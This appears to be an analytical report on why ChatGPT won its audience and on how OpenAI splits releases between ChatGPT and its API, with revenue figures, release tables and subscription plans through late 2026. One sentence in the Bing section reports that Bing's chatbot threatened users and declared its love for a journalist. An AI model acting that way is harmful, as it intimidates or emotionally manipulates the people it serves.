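Bing is a useful case because it briefly had a better model than ChatGPT. Microsoft launched its new Bing on 7 February 2023 with an early version of GPT-4, five weeks before OpenAI offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT. Bing could also search the web. If people had simply chosen the product with the best model, many of ChatGPT's users should have switched.

Bing gained some users after Microsoft added a chatbot. Microsoft announced in March 2023 that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, and that about a third of the people trying the chatbot preview were new to Bing. But StatCounter, which estimates market shares from website traffic, put Bing at about 3.4% of the world's searches at the end of 2023, less than one percentage point more than before the chatbot launched.

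Microsoft made Bing's chatbot harder to use than ChatGPT. People had to join a waiting list and, at first, use Microsoft's own browser. After long conversations in which the chatbot threatened users and declared its love for a journalist, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. It also didn't confirm that the model was GPT-4 until OpenAI launched GPT-4. Bing is therefore a fairly good example of a strong model in poor packaging. The example is imperfect because the bad behaviour came partly from the model, and a better-behaved version might have done well with the same interface.

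In March 2023, Thompson expected Bing to gain less than Microsoft hoped, because ChatGPT already had the public's attention and, in his opinion, was nicer to use. Altman has since told Stratechery that even when he was helping Microsoft launch Bing, he had some hope that OpenAI would be the one to disrupt Google's search business.

### DeepSeek's free app

Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek challenged OpenAI in a similar way to how OpenAI had challenged Google. It released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025 and offered it in a free phone app. A week later, the app had passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. That same day, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, as investors worried that AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed.

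DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had put behind a subscription. Altman told Stratechery that DeepSeek had a good model, but he did not think the app spread because of the model's ability. He gave more credit to two packaging choices. DeepSeek let everyone use its reasoning model for free, and it showed the model's reasoning as it worked, which OpenAI had decided to hide. OpenAI soon changed both policies, giving free users a small reasoning model on 31 January and showing a more detailed version of its models' reasoning a week later.

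Altman had an obvious interest in this explanation, since it implies that OpenAI's models had not fallen behind. The explanation also doesn't fit well with what happened in November 2024, when DeepSeek put an early version of R1 on its free chat page, with its reasoning on display and a limit of 50 messages a day. AI researchers noticed, but the general public did not. By January the model was better, DeepSeek had a phone app, and it had published R1's weights for anyone to download. Newspapers were also full of reports that a Chinese company had matched America's best labs for a fraction of the cost. Any of these could explain why the public noticed in January.

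Stratechery's interviewer suggested that DeepSeek seemed like an enormous advance to some people because they hadn't used ChatGPT since trying it with GPT-3.5 and had missed all the models in between. If so, both the model and the packaging mattered. The app made people look again, and they were impressed by two years of progress, much of it available elsewhere.

DeepSeek's success did ChatGPT little visible harm. Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million by August. DeepSeek had matched ChatGPT's best features at a lower price, yet people who already used ChatGPT largely stayed or used both.

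### Chatbots in front of existing users

Some companies could add a chatbot to a product people already used instead of attracting them to a new one. Meta put Meta AI into WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, and in May 2025 claimed a billion monthly users for it. That was more than a year before ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users.

Epoch AI doubts that Meta AI's monthly user count means much. It is unclear how many people chose to use Meta AI and how many triggered it by accident, for instance while searching for a message, and one accidental use in a month would be enough to count someone as a user. In Epoch AI's US poll, Meta AI was far behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, though this may be partly because WhatsApp is most popular outside the United States.

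Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, is a better comparison with ChatGPT because it ran on OpenAI's technology. Snap, which owns the messaging app, gave it to all users in April 2023 and pinned it to the top of their conversation lists. By June, Snap reported that 150 million people had sent it more than 10 billion messages. Many users, annoyed that they couldn't remove it without paying, left one-star reviews. Putting a chatbot in front of people evidently gets them to try it, but these figures are weak evidence of whether they would have looked for it themselves.

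Google's experience is harder to classify. It opened its Bard chatbot in March 2023 with a small version of LaMDA, and the reception was poor despite Google's name and enormous audience. The product, now called Gemini, did much better once Google had improved its models. From August to November 2025, its monthly users increased by about 30%, compared with 5% for ChatGPT, according to Epoch AI. In November, its users spent an average of 11 minutes a day in the app, more than twice as long as in March but less than the 17 minutes ChatGPT's users spent. In the poll, 24% of voters had used Gemini in the previous week.

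Google had a huge audience throughout, so its improved models probably explain much of Gemini's later growth. But Google was promoting Gemini heavily at the same time, and many new users came for an image-editing tool that went viral in late August 2025. ChatGPT also had less room to grow because it was already bigger.

In these cases, companies changed several things at once and usually chose their packaging to suit the model they had. Meta limited BlenderBot partly because it was unreliable, for example, so the effects of the weak model and the cautious release are hard to separate. None of these cases was a controlled experiment, which would have randomly given people different models on the same page, at the same price and in the same month.

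### The case for packaging

Supporters of the packaging explanation can point out that the models were already available, but users came only after OpenAI added the chat page. OpenAI's staff knew the model best and expected little from it, so its abilities alone did not seem likely to make it succeed. Neither GPT-4 in Bing nor better free chatbots drew users away from ChatGPT. Most people ask fairly simple questions. Epoch AI found that 58% of AI users had looked up information in the past week, while 18% had used AI for technical tasks, and asked how much progress on difficult programming and mathematics matters to most users.

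Altman seems to value the audience more than the model. In 2025, Stratechery asked him whether a website with a billion daily users or the most advanced model would be worth more in five years, and he chose the website. Users go to such a site directly, so its owner doesn't have to pay to attract them and can switch models without losing them.

Altman's answer, though, is about what a company should want to own, not what first attracted users. The evidence since then is also mixed. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* puts Claude's monthly users at 56 million in the second quarter of 2026, a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience. Yet Constantin reports that Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the same quarter. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which pay much more per user and can switch to whichever model does the job best. With these customers,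 the billion-user website has so far been less of an advantage than Altman suggested. His view has held up better in the consumer market, where a strong model has not brought Anthropic an audience close to ChatGPT's. Americans who installed Claude in early 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT in the following month.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that products matter but don't think OpenAI understood this. In their 2024 essay *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good.*, they argue that ChatGPT's early success misled the industry. People found so many uses for the chatbot that developers thought they didn't need to find out what customers wanted. Google and Microsoft rushed AI into everything they sold, while OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on models and neglected products. They note that OpenAI took six months to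 release an iPhone app for ChatGPT and eight to release one for Android.

They also say that a language model still needs lower cost, reliability, privacy, safety and a suitable interface before it becomes a dependable product. Several of these depend as much on the model as on anything around it. If OpenAI neglected its product so badly, good packaging in the ordinary sense can hardly explain ChatGPT's first six months, when it was a free service on a simple page.

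### The case for a quality threshold

The opposing view starts from the early product's flaws. ChatGPT had no app, was often overloaded and could not search the web, but people used it anyway. Four months after the launch, Thompson wrote in Stratechery that "ChatGPT is so good people find a way to use it," and compared it with the early Google. Unlike on a social network, users gained nothing directly when their friends joined, so ChatGPT had to spread by word of mouth. Thompson concluded that product quality was what counted, though by "product" he meant the model and the page together.

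A more precise version of this view is that packaging helps only once a model is good enough. Packaging then decides which product people choose, whereas an attractive free page for a weaker model only shows more people that the chatbot is bad. This quality threshold explains why BlenderBot failed on a free page, why Bard disappointed and Gemini later grew, and why DeepSeek's chat page attracted the public only after R1 replaced a weaker version. It also fits OpenAI's early decision to put off building a chatbot because its models were too weak.

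Nobody knew how good a model had to be to win a mass audience until ChatGPT had won one. If every failure is taken as proof that the model was too weak, no evidence could count against the theory that model quality drove adoption. A fair test would have to set the required quality in advance, for instance as the share of everyday questions a model must answer correctly. There are also hints that the required quality was low. Altman told Stratechery that the original ChatGPT model "could barely be coherent". He was exaggerating, but if a model he found embarrassing could win a mass audience, a much better one was not essential.

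The 2025 essay *The Model is the Product* argues that developers increasingly train a product's behaviour into the model itself, so the product is no longer mainly something built around the model. Alexander Doria, the pen name of the French AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais, uses OpenAI's Deep Research as his main example. Deep Research searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to search, follow links and decide what to read next, rather than just connecting an existing model to a search engine and giving it instructions. Doria expects companies that only build software around other people's models to lose out to those that can train their own.

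He was writing about a later generation of products, but the argument also applies to ChatGPT. ChatGPT corrected false assumptions and could respond to a complaint largely because it was trained on conversations. A rival could copy the page in an afternoon, but copying that behaviour required human trainers and access to a good base model. However, developers could pay to use the trained model from March 2023 onwards, and the copies they built did not replace ChatGPT. The model may therefore account for most of ChatGPT's usefulness without explaining why people chose it over other companies' versions.

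### Could they work only together?

A third possibility is that neither the model nor the packaging would have achieved much alone. If so, asking how much of ChatGPT's success came from each has no single answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four possible combinations would have attracted this many million users:

| | Playground | Free chat page |
|---|---|---|
| Model without dialogue training | 1 | 4 |
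| Model with dialogue training | 3 | 100 |

Starting from the top left, adding the chat page first brings in 3 million users, and training the model then brings in another 96 million. Training the model first brings in only 2 million, and the page then adds 97 million. Whichever change comes second seems to account for nearly all the new users. This may be one reason the argument has lasted so long. For people who had watched the API since 2020, the new part was the page, while people who had tried earlier chatbots already knew that kind of page and saw a much better model.

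The real cases roughly cover parts of this table. The API offered a similar model without the chat page, and BlenderBot offered a similar page with a weaker model. Both attracted few people, while ChatGPT attracted a great many. We would expect this pattern if the model and the page depend on each other, but a threshold would also produce it. The cases are too few and too different to tell which explanation is right.

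The API and Bing weaken the claim that the model alone was responsible, and BlenderBot weakens the claim that a free chat page was enough. Better models probably explain why a chatbot could become popular in 2022 when earlier ones had not, but not why so many people chose ChatGPT over Bing in February 2023. ChatGPT's free and open page, familiar name and head start explain that choice more convincingly.

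## How did the consumer product change where OpenAI releases its models?

Once ChatGPT had an audience, OpenAI could release models there as well as through its API. In March 2023 Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes Stratechery, argued that OpenAI should give up the API. OpenAI kept it, and by late 2026 business customers supplied about half of the company's revenue. OpenAI now usually releases new general-purpose models in both places at once, although several of its best-known tools came to ChatGPT weeks or months before they reached the API.

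### Thompson's case against the API

Thompson uses the word aggregator for a company whose power over suppliers comes from users who choose its product directly. In Stratechery he applied the idea to ChatGPT roughly as follows:

1. People go to ChatGPT because they like it, so OpenAI doesn't depend on anyone else to reach them.
2. Other companies want to reach those people, so they build services that work inside ChatGPT.
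3. The added services make ChatGPT more useful, which attracts more people.
4. OpenAI gains power over the companies, because each of them needs its users more than it needs any one company.
5. The API contributes nothing to this. It supports other firms' products, obliges OpenAI to keep old versions working, and uses chips that ChatGPT needs.

The launch of plugins a week earlier persuaded Thompson that OpenAI had accepted its new role. Plugins let ChatGPT use outside services such as Expedia and OpenTable, and he could imagine OpenAI auctioning the right to be the default service in a category such as travel.

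The fifth step depends on computing power being scarce. Suppose OpenAI's computers can handle 100 units of work on a busy afternoon, while ChatGPT's users want 90 and developers want 30. If OpenAI serves the developers in full, it has 70 units left for ChatGPT, and more than a fifth of ChatGPT requests will be delayed or fail.

OpenAI had just closed the API for its Codex model, but after an outcry it kept the model available to researchers. Thompson thought this exception didn't go far enough, though he doubted that OpenAI would close its other APIs. He advised start-ups to consider buying the same models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, because Microsoft had built its business on supporting old software indefinitely.

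Ben Thompson of Stratechery raised the subject with Sam Altman two years later, when OpenAI had introduced a new version of its API and promised to maintain the old one. Altman said he wanted a handful of products with billions of users each, plus an API that would let people sign in to other companies' services with their OpenAI account and bring their preferences along. Thompson objected that Facebook had struggled to be both an aggregator and a platform for other firms, and had done better once smartphones forced it to settle for content and ads. Altman replied that OpenAI would be a platform only in the way Google is, through a sign-in that people use around the web. He added, "I don't think we can succeed at just doing one thing."

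By October 2025 Thompson had largely changed his mind. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he told Altman that he had probably been wrong to complain about the API, because OpenAI would soon have much more computing power. In the example above, 120 units would be enough for everybody.

But computing power remained scarce. In September 2026, Greg Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to choose which products to keep. It cancelled its video app and kept the API. Thompson was right that OpenAI would have to drop something, but the API was a poor candidate. Developers pay for what they use and most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so closing the API would have freed chips but also cut some of the revenue that pays for them.

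OpenAI also has a conflict of interest that more chips won't remove, because some of its API customers are competitors. Cursor, a popular code editor, uses models from several AI companies and competes with OpenAI's own coding agent. According to the Chinese business report *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor and then reversed the decision.

### Where the money comes from

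OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in November that consumers and businesses each supplied about half. Business revenue doubled in a quarter, while consumer revenue grew by 20%, according to 孙 (2026) in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*.

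| Part of the business | Share of revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers (subscriptions and advertising) | About half | July to September 2026 |
| Businesses (API, company subscriptions, agents) | About half | July to September 2026 |
| Advertising alone | About 6% | November 2026, annualised |
| API alone | About 27% (outside estimate) | 2025 |

Friar's growth rates fit the totals. If each half was worth $5 billion, businesses had paid $2.5 billion in the second quarter and consumers about $4.2 billion. The sum, $6.7 billion, matches the second-quarter revenue that Dina gives. Consumers therefore still supplied more than 60% of revenue in the spring.

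One of Friar's earlier statements is harder to reconcile with these numbers. In August she told shareholders that most of OpenAI's revenue already came from business customers, up from 40% at the start of the year, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC story. She may have been describing the most recent weeks instead of a whole quarter, or counting different things as business revenue. Earlier in the year she had predicted that business revenue would catch up with consumer revenue at the end of 2026, so either way it happened sooner than she had expected.

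OpenAI doesn't publish the API's share of revenue, and "business" revenue can't stand in for it because companies also buy ChatGPT subscriptions and agents. Sacra's *OpenAI's Early ChatGPT Monetization Strategy*, an investment research page, estimates the API's share at 27% and assigns the other 73% to ChatGPT. The estimate is rough at best and covers a year when OpenAI was much smaller. The API has since grown quickly. In January 2026 Altman announced that it had added more than $1 billion of annualised revenue in a month, an amount The Decoder put at about 5% of the company's total.

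OpenAI's advertising business is still small. The company began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in an annualised $1 billion, though 虎嗅网 puts that figure at $3 billion. OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads during 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It will probably miss the 2026 target by a wide margin. Even at an annualised $3 billion, or $250 million a month, ads would bring in only $1 billion over the last four months of the year, and they earned much less before September. The 2030 forecast also assumes that OpenAI's products will have 2.75 billion weekly users, more than twice as many as ChatGPT has now.

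If ads count as consumer revenue, consumer subscriptions make up a little over 40% of the total. They are probably still OpenAI's largest single source of income, unless the API has overtaken them.

OpenAI's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualised revenue usually means the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, but OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure.

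### Which channel gets a model first?

The table compares the two channels since ChatGPT's launch. It covers the main general-purpose models and the best-known new abilities. For releases up to 2025, it uses the dates OpenAI announced at the time. In a bundled release, a new model and a new delivery channel, such as a chat page or an agent, reach the public together.

| Release | In ChatGPT | In the API | Gap | Bundled? |
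|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's first model | 30 November 2022 | 1 March 2023 | ChatGPT first by 91 days | Yes, with the chat page |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 by invitation, 6 July for paying developers | None, or 114 days | No |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 May 2024 | None | Partly, with a Mac app |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024, for the biggest customers | None for those customers | No |
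| Operator | 23 January 2025 | 11 March 2025 | ChatGPT first by 47 days | Yes, with a web-browsing agent |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 26 June 2025 | ChatGPT first by 144 days | Yes, with a research agent |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | None | No |
| GPT-4o image generation | 25 March 2025 | 23 April 2025 | ChatGPT first by 29 days | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 May 2025 | 14 April 2025 | API first by 30 days | No |
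| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September 2026 (launch) | By the end of September | Unclear, under four weeks | No |
| Images 2.5 | 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 | None | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30 September 2026 (launch) | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 (launch) | By 5 December | Unclear, under three weeks | No |

The 2026 dates come from 孙 and 虎嗅网, and may be a day later than the American dates because of the time difference. For the GPT-6 models, the ChatGPT column gives the general launch date, and the API column gives a date by which developers were certainly using the model. For example, demand for Astra had already raised OpenAI's API sales in the quarter that ended on 30 September.

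Excluding the three GPT-6 rows, whose order is unclear, four of the 11 releases reached ChatGPT first, one reached the API first, and six reached both at the same time. But those six include GPT-4 and o1-preview, which most developers could not use on the first day. If those two count as reaching ChatGPT first, the ChatGPT-first total rises to six and the simultaneous total falls to four.

Bundling explains the release order better than a general preference for ChatGPT does. All three fully bundled releases reached ChatGPT first, by an average of 94 days. Among the other eight, only image generation clearly did. This makes sense because OpenAI built Operator and deep research as finished tools that browse the web and carry out a series of steps. Developers can't do much with the models behind these tools until OpenAI also packages the parts around them, such as the browser and the search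 engine.

Three cases are too few to be sure, and OpenAI had other reasons for some of the delays. It held deep research back from the API while it studied whether people could use the model for mass persuasion. The delay in bringing image generation to the API fits Thompson's worry about scarce chips. Two days after the launch, Altman wrote that demand was melting OpenAI's chips, and the company temporarily limited how many images people could make. Opening the API that week would have increased demand further.

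GPT-4.1 was a model for developers, designed for programming and following detailed instructions. OpenAI at first said that it would be available only through the API, but added it to ChatGPT a month later because users had asked for it.

OpenAI released Images 2.5 in ChatGPT and the API at the same time, whereas developers had waited four weeks for the 2025 image generator. Along with the release of GPT-5, this suggests that OpenAI has moved towards simultaneous releases. ChatGPT has therefore ended the period when developers always saw new models first, but it hasn't replaced the API as the place where OpenAI releases them.

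The table is also a simplification, because it is becoming harder to tell a model from a product. When Thompson asked Brockman whether Astra was a model release or a product release, Brockman answered, "These things do blur together." He called Astra a model release first and foremost. But the improvement he picked out was its ability to use a computer by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard, and people only notice that ability if a product gives the model a computer to use.

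### Plugins, GPTs and apps

OpenAI has tried three times to bring other companies' services into ChatGPT. Plugins, introduced in March 2023, gave the model a written description of an outside service and the requests it accepted. If someone asked for a hotel, the model could write a request to Expedia. ChatGPT's software sent it, and the model used the reply in its answer.

Thompson was delighted with the Instacart plugin, which came close to ordering groceries for him, but he noticed that people had to select a plugin before using it and could load only three at a time. OpenAI shut plugins down in spring 2024, and Altman said in the October 2025 interview that they "didn't work".

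In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and files. Altman said these did work and got a surprising amount of use, though mostly inside companies or for people's own routines. They did not create the marketplace that Thompson had expected from plugins.

The third attempt, apps inside ChatGPT, began in October 2025 with partners that included the property site Zillow. An app can show its own interface in the conversation, so a user who asks for houses sees Zillow's map and listings there. Altman said he had rejected a design in which ChatGPT would collect Zillow's results and display them itself. He thought that would have been slightly easier for users but terrible for the partners. In the released version, ChatGPT names the partner, and the user links an account with that company.

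This arrangement is more generous than Thompson's theory would predict. An aggregator with enough power over its suppliers can insist on controlling the customer relationship. Thompson asked Altman whether OpenAI could now dictate terms. Altman said no, adding that he wanted new start-ups to be able to grow through ChatGPT. OpenAI also benefited from being generous because plugins had failed and it needed companies to build for ChatGPT again.

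Computer use could change that balance. Brockman told Stratechery that for two years, AI products had needed a connector written for each piece of software, which left out every program without an API. He called Astra's ability to operate ordinary software "almost this universal connector". If it works well enough, ChatGPT could search Zillow's website without Zillow's help, unless Zillow blocked it. OpenAI would depend much less on persuading other companies to build apps, and those companies would lose much of their say over how their services appear in ChatGPT.

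### A separate app for video

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, its video-generation model, in a new phone app rather than in ChatGPT. People could use the app to make short clips and scroll through other people's. This was also a bundled release, and the model reached the API six days later.

Altman said OpenAI had considered adding Sora to ChatGPT. It decided against this because ChatGPT is "such an intensely personal and private thing for people", and a social feed might have made them wonder whether they should still confide in it. Access to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users was therefore not automatically an advantage for a new product, because the product could conflict with what they expected ChatGPT to be for.

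The app was an early hit. Altman said that in its first few days more than 30% of active users were making videos themselves, far above the 1% expected in online communities under a common rule of thumb. But he already saw a financial problem. Many people were making jokes to send to three friends, and he said advertising could not cover the cost of generating video for so small an audience, so some users would have to pay for each clip.

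OpenAI cancelled Sora in 2026. Brockman called it amazing technology but said OpenAI could not put consumer entertainment ahead of its other work. According to 孙, The Information reported that OpenAI gave up the video app and other projects while putting more resources into Codex.

Sora shows that good packaging is not enough. It had a capable model, a free app and plenty of attention, yet each use cost OpenAI money that it had no good way to recover. ChatGPT started with the same problem, but text is much cheaper to generate than video, and many people were willing to pay for a subscription.

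### From Codex to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI closed the API for its programming model Codex in March 2023, and two years later it gave the name to a new product. The new Codex is an agent, meaning software in which a model carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A programmer describes a problem, and the agent reads the code, changes it, runs tests and returns the result for review. Programmers can use it within ChatGPT or as a separate tool on their own computers.

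OpenAI then used Codex as the basis for a redesigned ChatGPT. ChatGPT Work applies the same approach to documents, data analysis and other office tasks. Thompson believes the change was necessary because Codex can save notes to a file and reread them later. Brockman agreed that this note-taking had worked far better than anyone had a right to expect. Two years earlier, he said, people had thought models would need to take in enormous amounts of text at once, but saved notes turned out to meet much of that need.

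A chat page also makes it hard for people to notice that a model has improved. Brockman said that chat as a product is "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models", because people who use it in place of a search engine may not benefit from a smarter model. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water gets the same answer from GPT-3.5 and Astra. The difference shows on long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program.

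In 2022, the chat page let people see what GPT-3.5 could do, but four years later it obscured some of what OpenAI's best models could do. Altman had noticed a version of this problem in 2025. After GPT-5 launched, he told Stratechery that AI enthusiasts and ordinary people used the product in extremely different ways, and that OpenAI had not taken building one product for both seriously enough.

Most people have not yet moved from chat to agents. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that more than 35 million people a week used ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is a large number for professional software but less than 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. At the same event, OpenAI presented Dots, which are agents for companies. They carry out tasks across several applications and can use Codex and ChatGPT Work.

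Thompson suggested to Brockman that OpenAI was imposing its internal structure on its customers by putting people who had not realised what agents could do into a product built for programmers. Brockman accepted that a billion people would need help to change their habits. He thought the AI could provide some of that help, for instance by telling users that it could do more if they connected their calendars. He also rejected the division between consumer and business products. He expected people to want one system that can book a haircut, give health advice and do their work.

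### Was the consumer product a distraction?

Thompson's last criticism is almost the reverse of his first. In 2023 he thought selling to other companies would distract OpenAI from its consumer product. In September 2026 he asked Brockman whether such a big consumer hit had been "almost a negative", because it used up chips and attention while business customers became the more valuable market. Brockman said OpenAI's staff argue about this all the time, and that there was some truth to the charge that the company had been late to agents.

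Anthropic's results are the best evidence for the criticism. In the third quarter of 2026 the company, which sells mainly to businesses, reported revenue of $17 billion, against OpenAI's $10 billion. Dina explains that the gap is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. But Anthropic was also close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million, whereas OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The companies define these losses differently, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

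It is less clear that ChatGPT caused the problem. OpenAI spends heavily on training models and on data centres, and it has not published what its free users cost. Altman also attributed the slow arrival of programming agents to the models, not the product. In March 2025 he told Stratechery that nobody was doing this kind of programming "for real yet". If he was right, more attention from product teams would not have helped much at that point.

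OpenAI was not especially late to develop agents, but its consumer product plausibly slowed their release to developers. It released Operator and deep research at the start of 2025, but put both in ChatGPT first, for subscribers on its most expensive plan. Anthropic had offered developers a model that could operate a computer through its API since October 2024. Companies that wanted to build on this ability could therefore start with Anthropic's model almost five months before OpenAI's equivalent reached them.

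Brockman replies that a billion users are "an investment" that will pay off as models become more capable. His best example is health. About 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about it, and OpenAI is also building products for doctors and hospitals. By serving all three groups, he said, OpenAI might be able to find suitable clinical trial patients who would otherwise never hear of the trials. A company that sold only to hospitals could not do that. In 2025, Altman made the related point that people don't use Google at home and a different search engine at work. If they choose AI in the same way, ChatGPT's popularity should help OpenAI sell to their employers.

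The business figures give this argument some support. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in one quarter after it concentrated on agents and cut its prices, so its late start has not shut it out of the market. Consumers still pay it about $5 billion a quarter, which helps fund the models that businesses buy. But the doubling doesn't show that ChatGPT's audience was responsible. Friar credited programming tools, cybersecurity products and Dots, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). Anthropic has also won more business revenue without such an audience.

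The weeks after GPT-6.2 launched were a harder test for the investment theory. Several early testers disliked the model. 虎嗅网 reports that on launch day Altman called it very clever but conceded that OpenAI had much work to do to make it easier to use and to work with. Consumer and company spending then grew less than OpenAI had expected. Revenue held steady, so existing subscribers did not leave in large numbers, but a huge audience evidently doesn't protect the company's revenue growth when a new model disappoints.

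Brockman's claim is a prediction, and the most direct way to test it is to measure how many ChatGPT users take up agents. If the share stays near 3%, OpenAI will have spent years and used a great many chips serving people who mainly wanted a better search engine, and it will need advertising to cover the cost. If the share reaches even 15%, about 180 million people a week would be using OpenAI's agents, and the company would not have had to pay to attract most of them.

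## Who can use which model, and on what terms?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, everyone who got in used the same model for free. By late 2026, the company offered a free plan and five paid plans for individuals, with several models and separate limits for different tools. The terms of access now include whether a person may use a model, what it costs, how much they can use it, how much control they have over it and how long it stays available. OpenAI can restrict one of these terms while loosening another. In July 2026, it gave its new GPT-5.6 Sol model only to paying customers, and in August it stopped limiting how many text messages free users could send to a smaller model.

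### Free and paid plans

The table shows the plans for individuals in autumn 2026, with US prices. Its list of chat models comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October. Luna is a small model, Sol is larger, and Astra is the most capable.

| Plan | Monthly price | Model in ordinary chat | Ads | Daily voice limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | In some countries | Limited |
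| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | In some countries | 3 hours, with a smaller voice model |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | None | 3 hours |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol, with Astra as an option | None | 15 hours at $100, none at $200 |

In early December, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still named GPT-5.6 Luna as the free model, probably because nobody had updated the page.

Free users can send as many everyday text messages as they like, subject to safeguards against abuse. File uploads, data analysis and image creation have their own limits. Until August 2026, free and Go users could run out of text messages too, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*. OpenAI explained the change by saying "Access shapes opportunity", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*. The offer presumably costs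 OpenAI less than it sounds, because Luna is the cheapest GPT-6 model for developers, according to the tracking page *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026).

Paying customers get better models, but it is becoming harder for them to tell how much use they are buying. From December 2026, Plus, Pro and Business customers have one allowance for ordinary chat, ChatGPT Work and the programming agent Codex (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*). OpenAI measures the allowance in tokens instead of messages, and quick "Instant" chat doesn't count towards it. For example, if the allowance were a million tokens, a hard question used 1,000 and a programming task used 200,000, four programming tasks would leave enough for only 200 hard questions. OpenAI did not disclose the actual size of the allowance when it announced the change.

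OpenAI can also change what a subscription includes without changing its price. In September 2026 it reopened the $200 plan to new customers with a lower allowance. Existing subscribers would keep their old allowance only until 29 October, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. On that day OpenAI cancelled the cut and gave the newer subscribers the old allowance too.

OpenAI adapts Go's price to some local markets. In Mexico, Go costs 110 pesos a month and Plus costs 399 (Medina, 2026, *ChatGPT gratis*). Plus costs about 3.6 times as much as Go there, compared with 2.5 times in the United States, so OpenAI's cheapest paid plan is cheaper relative to Plus in Mexico. In October 2026 OpenAI also began accepting MoMo, a Vietnamese payment service, for subscriptions bought on its website.

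### Advertising and excluded countries

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. It shows them only on the Free and Go plans, and not to users it identifies as under 18. When the test began, free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI also promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. By 21 October it had extended ads to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

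Advertising brings in only about a dollar per weekly ChatGPT user per year, based on the figures in OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), whereas an American on the Go plan pays $96 a year. OpenAI argues that advertising keeps ChatGPT free. It hasn't published what a free user costs, but given its losses, investors and paying customers probably still cover much of that cost. Advertising may support free access more in future.

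OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT or the API in mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran or North Korea, among other places. In July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries more strictly, which affected Chinese developers who had been getting around the restriction.

Some ChatGPT features are limited to certain countries, so subscribers to the same plan may get different features depending on where they live. OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents, for Pro subscribers in September 2026, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It offers the tool that connects ChatGPT to a user's bank accounts only in the United States.

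### What developers can rely on

A developer can request a model by a general name, such as gpt-4o, or a dated one, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI can make the general name point to a newer version, but the dated name keeps referring to the same version until OpenAI retires it. A company that uses a model to sort customer complaints can therefore measure the dated version's error rate on a thousand complaints, run a newer version on the same thousand, and switch only if the results are better. ChatGPT users cannot choose to stay on a fixed version in this way.

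OpenAI eventually retires its API models, which forces companies that use them to switch. It commits to at least six months' notice for generally available models, according to *OpenAI models*, a third-party tracker, but gives less for experimental versions. In April 2025, for example, it gave developers three months' notice that it would remove the GPT-4.5 preview.

Subscribers could use GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT for almost a year after OpenAI removed it from the API. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company gave 30 days' notice before retiring the model from ChatGPT in June 2026, and gave users of another model, o3, 90 days' notice. So models don't always stay available longer in the API than in ChatGPT, though the API's notice periods are usually longer and easier to predict.

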